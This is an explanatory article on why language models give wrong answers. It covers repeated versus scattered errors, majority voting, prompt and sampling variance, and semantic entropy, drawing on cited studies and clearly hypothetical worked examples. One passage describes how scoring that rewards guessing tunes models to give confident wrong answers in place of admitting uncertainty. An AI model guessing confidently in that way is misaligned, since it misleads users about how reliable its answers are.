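# Which language-model errors respond to prompting and which are fixed in the weights

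## Three ways a model can be wrong about the same question

A large language model continues a text piece by piece, following patterns it learned in training. Asked a factual question, it nearly always produces a fluent answer, but some of those answers are false. When an answer is false, asking again may produce the right answer, a different false answer, or the same false answer. Researchers study this difference under headings such as hallucination, prompt sensitivity and uncertainty estimation. It also matters for the common engineering practice of asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer.

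Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and every copy of the model uses the same weights. When several copies answer a question separately and then vote, they can correct only the errors that vary between attempts, because if every copy makes the same error, that error wins the vote.

### Thirty attempts at one question

Suppose someone asks a model what year a bridge opened, and the right answer is 1931. They word the question in ten equivalent ways, without hints, and collect three answers to each. The tallies below are hypothetical, but all three patterns occur in real models.

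| Pattern | The thirty answers | Right answers | Winner of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated error | 1913 twenty-eight times, 1918 twice | 0 | 1913 |
| Scattered error | Fourteen different years, none more than four times, 1931 never | 0 | Whichever wrong year happens to lead |
| Intermittent error | 1931 seventeen times, 1913 nine times, four other years once each | 17 | 1931 |

Repeated and scattered errors both score zero out of thirty, and voting corrects neither. But scattered errors are easier to detect without knowing the right answer. Someone who sees fourteen different years has good reason to distrust all of them, whereas twenty-eight answers of 1913 look just like a fact that the model has right.

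Voting gives the right answer in the intermittent case only because that answer, 1931, has the most votes. If the tallies were swapped, with 1913 coming up seventeen times and 1931 nine times, the error would still be intermittent, but the vote would return 1913.

A single answer cannot show which way a model is wrong. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives an example from Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct make the same mistake on a question about a pregnant woman whose doctors are testing her for Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffle the options, Llama3-8B changes its answer from one ordering to the next, while Llama3-8B-Instruct keeps choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would give both models the same score on that question.

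### What can change between attempts

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step the weights turn the text so far (the prompt, meaning whatever the user or the surrounding software supplies, plus the tokens already generated) into a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

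P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Each answer generated this way is a sample. Two samples from the same prompt can differ because the draws differ, and even a small difference in the draws may change the answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Given the same instructions each time, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

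Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens, with lower values favoring them more. At a temperature of zero, the program takes the most likely token at every step, and the result is called the greedy answer.

Many current models also generate thinking, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. Reasoning models do this by default, and other models do it when the prompt asks them to work step by step (chain of thought). The thinking is also sampled, and the model uses it when computing the answer, so two samples from the same prompt can reach their answers through different intermediate steps.

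The prompt, random draws, temperature and thinking can all change between attempts, but the weights stay the same unless the model is trained further or replaced. Switching models makes a large difference. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Many repeated errors seem specific to one set of weights, though models presumably share more of the errors that come from widespread myths.

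In the bridge example, the three answers to one wording differ only because of random sampling, while answers to different wordings can also differ because of the wording. If one wording yields 1913 three times and another yields 1931 three times, the wording probably caused the difference, and more samples of the first wording would mostly yield 1913. If every wording yields a mixture, sampling alone explains the variation, and one wording would have been enough. Knowing that an error repeated is therefore of little use without knowing whether the attempts used the same prompt, because an error can appear in every sample of one prompt and disappear under another.

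### The causes are hypotheses

An error's pattern doesn't reliably show its cause. Common causes are facts missing from the weights, facts learned incorrectly in training, facts that are in the weights but that a plain question doesn't elicit, reasoning mistakes, and sensitivity to the format of the prompt. Each cause suggests a pattern of errors but doesn't guarantee it.

When a model is missing a fact, nothing in its weights favours one answer, so its sampled answers should spread over everything plausible, and they often do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Only one of 365 dates is right, so a guess is almost always wrong, and the result is a scattered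 error.

A model that doesn't know a fact can still guess it when there are only a few options. When Ganesh and colleagues reordered the options for a question about the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, Llama3-8B-Instruct answered 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the order. The right answer is 4. This error is intermittent by definition, but a blind guess among four options is right one time in four, so an occasional correct answer is weak evidence that the fact is in the weights. A missing fact can also look like a repeated error, because at a very low temperature the model makes the same guess every time it sees the same prompt.

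A wrongly learned fact should produce a repeated error. Asked who was the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the civil rights movement, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks when the researchers reordered the worked examples that precede the question. Claudette Colvin had done it nine months earlier. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the model learned the popular version because it is more common online. This is plausible, but they based it on a web search for the question, and nobody inspected the training data. Tan and colleagues say the repeated errors they found may come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced in the later, supervised phase of training, but they don't determine which.

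A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may still have learned the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) show this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They began with questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked plainly. Then they put the same questions inside a longer prompt, for instance one in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the model now answered wrongly. Between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers counted as certain, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. For one Mistral model, "certain" meant that the first token of the answer had a probability above one half, so most samples of that prompt would have started the same wrong way. The models were small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the added text went well beyond a paraphrase (a rewording that keeps the meaning and adds no hint).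 One of the two prompts contained deliberate mistakes. The study therefore doesn't show how often milder rewordings have this effect.

Reasoning errors are also hard to classify. A slip in the reasoning should appear in some samples and not others, while a faulty method will fail the same way each time. Farquhar and colleagues treat systematic reasoning failures as a separate mechanism with similar symptoms. Some errors don't fit any of these expectations well. In ten independent trials reported by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1. The model was always wrong, but its answers varied, and a missing fact about the world can hardly be the reason because the word is in the prompt.

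### Hallucination and "I don't know"

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, where "confident" means only that the wording expresses no doubt. "I don't know" is not a hallucination under this definition, and neither is "I'm not sure, but maybe 1913", even if the year is wrong, because a reader who sees the doubt knows to check.

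Confidence in this sense is a property of the text, and it may not match the probabilities behind it. The model stated each of the three birthdays above flatly, so they are confident answers, but the spread of the samples shows that they are also very uncertain. Simhi and colleagues use "certainty" in the probabilistic sense.

Kim and colleagues reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% used the strict definition of a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four had done so in their own work.

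Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a score but never lower it, and developers who tune models to score well on such tests end up rewarding guesses. Some of the scattered errors in the literature are probably guesses from models that would have said "I don't know" without this tuning.

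### Labels in the literature

Different research groups have cut up the same territory with different tests, and their labels map only roughly onto the three patterns.

| Label | Who uses it | What the attempts are | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent error | Tan and colleagues | The greedy answer and 15 samples of one prompt | Repeated, across samples |
| Prompt-agnostic error | Ganesh and colleagues | One answer under each of 10 to 50 versions of the prompt | Repeated, across prompts |
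| Semantic illusion | Kim and colleagues | Paraphrases, changed instructions and changed sampling settings | Intermittent |
| Confabulation | Kim and colleagues | The same as for semantic illusion | Repeated or scattered |
| Confabulation | Farquhar and colleagues | Samples of one prompt | Scattered or intermittent |

The two definitions of repeated error differ in strictness as well as in what varies. Tan and colleagues require all sixteen answers to have the same wrong meaning. Ganesh and colleagues compute the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same answer, and call the question prompt-agnostic when that probability is at least 0.8. With twenty versions, this means about eighteen identical answers. They call anything below the threshold randomness, even if the model was right under the benchmark's default prompt.

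Kim and colleagues call an error a "semantic illusion" when a model answers the original prompt wrongly but gets the question right under at least one of the other conditions. The term comes from a trick question in psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to say two, although they know it was Noah. If the model happens to answer the original prompt correctly, Kim and colleagues do not count an error, however many of the paraphrases it gets wrong. Their tally therefore leaves out some intermittent errors that Ganesh and colleagues would record as randomness.

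"Confabulation" has different meanings in two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, changing with the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of draws). They exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception. Kim and colleagues (2026) use it for a confident error that no rewording or change of settings corrects, which can include a learned misconception. The Sotorasib answers are a confabulation under the 2024 definition, but would be a semantic illusion under the 2026 definition if the original prompt produced the wrong letter. The two definitions overlap only on scattered errors, such as the four different functions that LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave for the protein STARD10, none of which matched the reference answer.

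*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also from 2026, still uses the word in its older sense, for answers that are arbitrary or contradict one another across repeated generations. Ganesh and colleagues avoid the word, partly because it makes models sound human and partly because it implies a claim about what the models know.

Kim and colleagues also measured how common their categories are by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia and other short factual questions. With ten paraphrases and instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the questions the models got wrong were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations in their sense, and 2% drew an expression of uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic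 illusions barely changed. The drop in confabulations is smaller than it looks, because a question the model never gets right stops counting as a confabulation if the model admits doubt under even one condition. The labels also depend on how many prompts the researchers try, since an additional paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but cannot turn it back.

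## What voting and averaging can remove

The gain from voting on a question depends on p, the chance that a single attempt gets it right. Each attempt uses a prompt picked at random from a collection of wordings and draws one sample, so p averages over both prompts and samples. A p of 0.6 could mean that each wording works 60% of the time, or that six wordings out of ten always work and the other four never do. On a two-answer question, voting does equally well in both cases, as long as a new wording is picked at random for each attempt.

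### Where a growing vote ends up

Take a question with two possible answers and five attempts. The majority is right when at least three attempts are right, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a model answers a two-choice question correctly with probability 0.6, the majority of five independent attempts is correct with probability 0.68. If it answers correctly with probability 0.4, the majority is correct with probability 0.32. With 25 votes these figures become about 0.85 and 0.15, and with 101 votes they become 0.98 and 0.02. At exactly 0.5, voting changes nothing. As attempts accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the model's most probable answer wins. The Marquis de Condorcet published the two-answer version of this result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

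When a question has more than two possible answers, as most do, the right one can win with less than half the votes, because it only has to beat each wrong answer separately. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) measures a question's difficulty as the probability of the most likely wrong answer minus the probability of the right one. If the difference is negative, enough votes will get the question right. Suppose the right answer comes up 40% of the time and six wrong answers come up 10% each. Five votes, with ties broken at random, return the right answer about 60% of the time. If a single wrong answer came up the other 60% of the time, five votes would return the right answer only 32% of the time.

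*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzes a public log of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers to 500 competition math problems, with 256 samples per problem. The right answer made up more than half the samples on about 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%. So more than half of the problems that voting got right were ones this small model usually gets wrong.

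How quickly a vote settles depends on the margin between the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that with K independent votes, A possible answers and a margin of g, the vote returns the most common answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kg²/2). With two answers at 70% and 30%, this bound guarantees a 95% chance of returning the more common one after 38 votes. The bound is loose, since an exact calculation gives about 15. But the number of votes needed does grow with the inverse square of the margin, and at 51% against 49% the bound requires about 15,000. With a margin that small, a handful of votes picks between the two answers almost at random.

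### One hundred questions

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, and whenever it gets a question right only some of the time, its wrong answers to that question are all the same.

| Questions | One sample | Five votes | Unlimited votes | Right answer ever produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 always right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 15 repeated errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 scattered errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
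| 10 right 70% of the time | 7.0 | 8.4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 right 30% of the time | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 68.5 | 69.2 | 70 | 75 |

Voting over five answers adds 0.7 points, and no number of votes can add more than 1.5. Voting has no effect on 85 of the 100 questions, and on the other 15, its losses cancel some of its gains.

A second model with p = 0.685 on every question would also score 68.5, but five votes would raise its score to 81.7 and unlimited votes to 100. Single-sample accuracy is therefore almost no help in predicting how much voting will add. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) studies what can be learned from a second sample per question on a test set with known answers. Liu proves that three votes must beat one whenever pairs with one right and one wrong answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong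 answers. In the 100-question example, 6.3% of pairs are mixed and 28.4% are doubly wrong, so this guarantee does not apply. Liu's formulas put the three-vote score between 66.0 and 71.4, and the true score is 68.9.

Adding votes can also raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Suppose each question has only two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. It scores 67.5% with one attempt, 69.9% with a majority vote over three or five, and 69.4% with seven. With more attempts its score falls toward 50%, because accuracy on the easier questions is already close to 100% while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling toward zero. Chen and colleagues found this pattern when GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions, though on some tasks accuracy only rose or only fell.

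*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the losses from voting question by question on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times under one fixed prompt. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise while most questions get worse because a question the model gets right 20% of the time has only 20 points to lose, while one it gets right 50% of the time has 50 to gain. These losses matter little to someone who cares about the average score, but the average gain is small for 64 times the computation. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna held back to confirm the effect, Qwen's average didn't change.

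### Right answers that lose the vote

The last column of the table shows how many questions the model would answer correctly at least once if asked enough times. Researchers call this coverage, and it rises quickly with the number of samples. Five samples per question are enough to cover about 74 of the 100 questions.

On the five hard questions, the right answer makes up 30% of the samples and its rival 70%, so a majority vote picks the rival. Picking out the right answer requires a checker, a way to recognize it that doesn't depend on how often it appears. A programmer can run code against tests, and a mathematician can check a formal proof with a proof assistant. For the bridge that opened in 1931, the only comparable check is to look up the year, which leaves little need for the samples.

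On the competition problems that Bay and Yearick analyzed, 256 samples per problem included a right answer to 88% of them, but voting levelled off at 45% accuracy after about 64 samples. The gap was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With 10,000 samples per problem, the model produced a right answer to practically all of them, but voting chose it for only 87%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced Google's Minerva models, had already reported that voting stops improving long before coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples.

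Imperfect checkers perform somewhere between voting and a perfect checker. A wrong program can pass a short list of tests, and a scoring model that gives higher scores to common answers does no better than a vote. A model's probabilities for its own answers are also a poor substitute for a checker. Ranking Minerva's answers by them did clearly worse than voting.

Agreement among the samples can also be a misleading sign of correctness, though it takes no extra sampling to measure. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer when at least six of eight samples agreed and holding a 64-sample vote otherwise. This rule used fewer samples than always voting, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points. But on hard questions, high agreement often meant that the samples repeated the same error. Among the questions where the samples agreed most, Qwen's leading answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's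 28.6%. Llama's rate is barely above chance if the questions have four options.

Making the attempts more varied doesn't necessarily close the gap between voting and using a checker either. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. A checker can pick out the right answer even if it appears only once, so spreading the attempts over more answers tends to help. Voting benefits only if the spread makes the right answer the most common one, and the spread can also push the right answer out of first place.

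### More prompts or more samples

The discussion so far has assumed that every attempt uses its own wording. In practice, people often use a few prompts and sample each one several times. The gain from voting or averaging then depends on how much of the variation in answers to a question comes from the wording and how much from sampling.

Give each wording its own chance of success. The prompt variance is how much these chances differ from wording to wording. The sampling variance is what remains between samples of one wording: if a wording works with probability w, its samples vary by w(1 − w), and the sampling variance is the average of this over all the wordings. The two add up to p(1 − p). If someone draws m prompts at random, takes n samples of each and averages the results (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the variance of that average is

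(prompt variance)/m + (sampling variance)/(mn)

If half the wordings of a question produce a correct answer 90% of the time and the other half 50%, then p = 0.7, the prompt variance is 0.04 and the sampling variance is 0.17.

| Ten attempts | Prompt part | Sampling part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 10 samples | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| 5 prompts, 2 samples each | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
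| 10 prompts, 1 sample each | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.021 |

The sampling part depends only on the total number of attempts. The prompt part shrinks only when there are more prompts, so a thousand samples of one wording would still leave it at 0.04. If the number of attempts is fixed and new wordings take no effort to write, one sample per prompt is therefore always at least as good as any other split. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for an estimate with the same two-part variance.

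If someone picks one of these wordings at random and samples it five times, the majority answer is right about 75% of the time. The majority answer from five wordings sampled once each is right 84% of the time. The difference would vanish if every wording worked equally well. If seven wordings in ten always worked and the rest never did, sampling one wording repeatedly would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

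Drawing more prompts from the same collection, or more samples, does not change p. If the question has p = 0.3 and one rival answer, both terms still shrink and the average approaches 0.3. If three wordings in ten always work and the rest always fail, a majority vote over five wordings is right 16% of the time, against 30% for a single wording. A different, better collection of prompts could raise p. Liu's analysis likewise treats a random choice of prompt as part of one fixed procedure, and a different collection of prompts as a different procedure.

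When a practitioner uses each prompt on a fixed list once, instead of drawing prompts at random, the differences between prompts can be harmless or even useful. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on juries, gives an extreme example. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time. If two voters are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, their average accuracy is still 70%, but the majority verdict is always right.

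When a model is scored on a whole test, the largest part of the variance in correctness usually comes from differences between questions. In the 100-question example, these account for about 85% of the variance, and prompts and samples together account for the other 15%. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made a similar split for current models on standard tests, using prompt changes such as typos, padding and paraphrases. For some models, up to half of the variance arose within questions. The study ran each prompt only once, so this figure combines prompt and sampling variance. It also doesn't measure how much voting could help, since a question with p = 0.3 contributes as much to it as a question with p = 0.7. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a related split into bias and variance.

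The best way to divide a fixed number of calls between prompts and repeats therefore depends on the goal. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) recommends repeating each prompt about as many times as there are prompts. This doesn't contradict the rule of one sample per prompt, because Nowak's prompts are different questions and the aim is to measure how often a model disagrees with its own usual answer. Measuring that requires more than one answer to each question.

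### Effective votes

Another way to describe all this is to ask how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth. Suppose n votes have the same chance of being right and any two of them have correlation r. Correlation inflates the variance of their average by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the average is as precise as one from

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. Ten votes at r = 0.5 count as 1.8, and no number of votes at that correlation can count as more than 2 (in general, 1/r). In the example with wordings at 90% and 50%, two samples of the same wording have a correlation of 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. Ten of them count as 3.7 votes, while ten samples of ten wordings count as ten.

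In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers that labelled whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, while simulated independent voters with the same error rates scored about 94%. Changing the prompt or temperature left the effective number of votes about the same. Errors would probably be even more correlated among copies of one model.

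The formula is easy to misuse, though. It requires equal chances of success and equal correlations, although Bay and Yearick show that the average correlation will do if the pairs differ. More importantly, it describes the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a vote. Suppose that nine votes are copies of a single draw half the time and independent the other half. Any two votes then have a correlation of 0.5, so by the formula, the nine are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes. If each vote has a 70% chance of being right and there are two possible answers, the majority of the nine is right 80% of the time, while one or two independent votes would be right 70% of the time.

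The correlation also depends on whether the question is held fixed. Across the whole 100-question test, two samples have a correlation of 0.85 because some questions are easy for this model and others impossible. On any one question, the samples are independent and the correlation is zero. Bay and Yearick found a similar difference in the competition-problem log, where the correlation was 0.40 across problems and close to zero between separate runs on the same problem. The correlation across problems affects how precisely repeated samples measure a benchmark score. It doesn't limit a vote on one question, which depends on whether the most common answer is right.

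The jury theorem needs voters who are right more than half the time and vote independently. For a question drawn at random from the 100, the model is right 68.5% of the time, but its votes are far from independent. Once the question is fixed, the votes are independent, but on 30 of the 100 questions the model is right less than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two conditions are generally in tension. They regard the conclusion that huge groups are infallible as a product of unjustified premises, and defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable. For copies of one model, even the weaker claim holds only on average and not on every test, as the rising and falling curves above show.

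### Where the arithmetic breaks

Voting can recover a right answer that appears in fewer than half the samples only if the wrong samples are split among several answers. With two possible answers, all the wrong samples agree, so any question with p below 0.5 eventually loses the vote. Multiple-choice questions also let the model score by guessing. If the ten scattered errors in the example were questions with four options and the model guessed evenly among them, the single-sample score would rise from 68.5 to 71, and the number of questions answered correctly at least once would rise from 75 to 85, with no change in what the model knows. Coverage figures from multiple-choice tests are therefore close to meaningless once there are more than a few samples. A vote on those ten questions would return whichever option happened to lead, and any slight preference for one position in the list would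 decide it.

Averages also mislead when the correlation differs by question. Suppose the wording decides everything on half the questions, so that ten samples of one prompt count as one vote, and makes no difference on the other half, so that ten samples count as ten votes. The average correlation is 0.5, which the formula turns into 1.8 effective votes, a figure that is wrong for every question in the set. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes a related objection to Kohli's measure, that an average over all questions can miss a gain concentrated in a few. The paper focuses on questions where a single ballot can change the result. It cites a competition system by Akinfaderin and Diallo that runs a symbolic solver, a checker of the kind described above, when five models split three to two. Close votes are a sensible place to focus effort, but a repeated error never produces one, so a rule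 of this kind would leave the 15 repeated errors in the example uncorrected.

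## Asking the same question many times

Researchers mostly sample one prompt many times to catch errors, assuming that scattered answers are less reliable. Anyone who plans to choose an answer by vote can also use the spread to judge whether more samples could change the result.

### Measuring the spread of the answers

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning, and a measure that counts them as different answers makes a model look unsure when it isn't. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to avoid this problem, and Farquhar and colleagues turned it into a general error detector in their 2024 paper in *Nature*.

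1. Sample ten answers to one prompt at temperature 1. Draw one more at temperature 0.1 and treat it as the model's actual answer when checking whether the model is right.
2. Go through the ten answers and group them by meaning. An answer joins a group if it and the group's first member entail each other (each implies the other, given the question). Otherwise it starts a new group.
3. Work out the probability P(c) of each group c, and compute −Σ P(c) ln P(c) over all the groups.

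The standard version gets P(c) from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it generated. Some companies don't reveal those, so there is also a "discrete" version, in which P(c) is just the fraction of the samples that fall into the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well. For ten answers it gives these values, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

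| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten alike | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| All ten different | 2.30 |

The third row is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61.

Entropy measures how divided the samples are, not whether the majority is right, because the calculation doesn't use the right answer. Ten answers of 1913 to the bridge question have an entropy of 0, and so do ten answers of 1931. A 5/3/2 split has an entropy of 1.03 whether 1931 gets five votes or two.

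Ten samples are also too few for an entropy of 0 to rule out that the model sometimes answers correctly. A model that answers 1913 on 74% of its attempts has a 5% chance of giving that answer ten times in a row. An occasional right answer would lose a majority vote, but someone who can check the answers could still find it by sampling more.

The grouping step uses a second language model to judge entailment and can split answers too finely. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the two answers went into different groups and the question got a high entropy, even though the answers didn't conflict.

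Longer texts need an extra step because two versions can differ without either being false. If a model writes someone's biography twice, one version may cover the person's family and the other their career. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 break its biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 separate claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, they generated questions that it would answer, asked GPT-4 those questions, and averaged the entropies of its answers. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

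### How well the spread predicts errors

The usual score for an error detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector assigns more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For semantic entropy, more confidence means lower entropy. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

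Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the raw strings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

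The method targets only confabulations as Farquhar and colleagues define them. It leaves out learned misconceptions, systematic reasoning failures, and false statements that a model makes because training rewarded them. The tests counted every wrong answer, including these, so they regard their scores as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a principal kind of error, because semantic entropy beat the trained classifier, which can in principle spot other kinds too. This seems like weak evidence to the extent that the classifier was simple, since it could have done worse for that reason alone.

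### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan and colleagues measured self-consistent and inconsistent errors separately in five sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four of Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), using TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all agreed, and inconsistent otherwise. A model can therefore make an inconsistent error in 15 of 16 answers, and voting would not correct it.

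Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so they make up a larger share of the bigger models' errors.

The number of consistent errors can stay level as models grow even if the models get different questions wrong. A larger model may learn some of the answers that a smaller one consistently got wrong, while settling on a single wrong answer to questions where the smaller one wavered. Tan and colleagues report only totals, which don't show whether this happened. The 9.6% overlap between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 70B suggests that many of the questions differ, though that comparison is between two model families, not between sizes within one. The Llama model also didn't necessarily get the other 90.4% right, since it could have been wrong in some other way or only some of the time.

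The temperature also affects how many errors count as self-consistent. Suppose the answer is a single token, and at temperature 1 a model gives its most likely wrong answer 80% of the time and one alternative 20% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, so the first answer appears 94% of the time. The chance that 15 samples all agree rises from about 4% to about 40%, with no change in the weights or the prompt. Some of Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors would presumably have been inconsistent at temperature 1.

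To see how detectors cope, they built two test sets for each model and dataset, one in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error and one in which every wrong answer was inconsistent. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
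| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 |

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the text.

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. It measures disagreement among samples, and Tan and colleagues selected errors for which all the samples agreed, so nearly every error in that test set should have an entropy near 0. Most of the right answers do too. If all the errors had an entropy of exactly 0 and 8% of the right answers showed some spread, the AUROC would be 0.46. Across the four models and two datasets they tested, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent ones.

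The other rows are more informative, because nothing in the definition forces a probe to do badly. The probes got worse, as Tan and colleagues emphasize, but 0.79 is still far better than chance. The model's hidden states therefore carry some sign of the error even when sixteen answers in a row don't.

This also explains how a detector can have a decent overall AUROC while missing one kind of error entirely. When every kind of error is compared with the same right answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the errors. With the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of 0.80 on a test where 20% of the errors were self-consistent, and 0.67 where 50% were. If self-consistent errors make up a growing share as models grow, semantic entropy should work less well on larger models.

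Farquhar and colleagues didn't see that. Their AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 as model size increased from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used older models and sampled at temperature 1, either of which could explain the difference, but neither paper compares the two designs on the same models.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

So far the prompt has stayed fixed, which means a repeated error could come from either the prompt or the weights. Two papers with Adi Simhi as first author separate these causes by starting from questions that a model has been shown to answer correctly.

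Both use the same test of knowledge. The model sees three worked examples and then the question, and answers six times, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5. It counts as knowing the answer if all six attempts match the reference answer exactly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports how three base models (models without instruction tuning) did on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google.

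| Model | Dataset | Right 6 of 6 | Right 1 to 5 times | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

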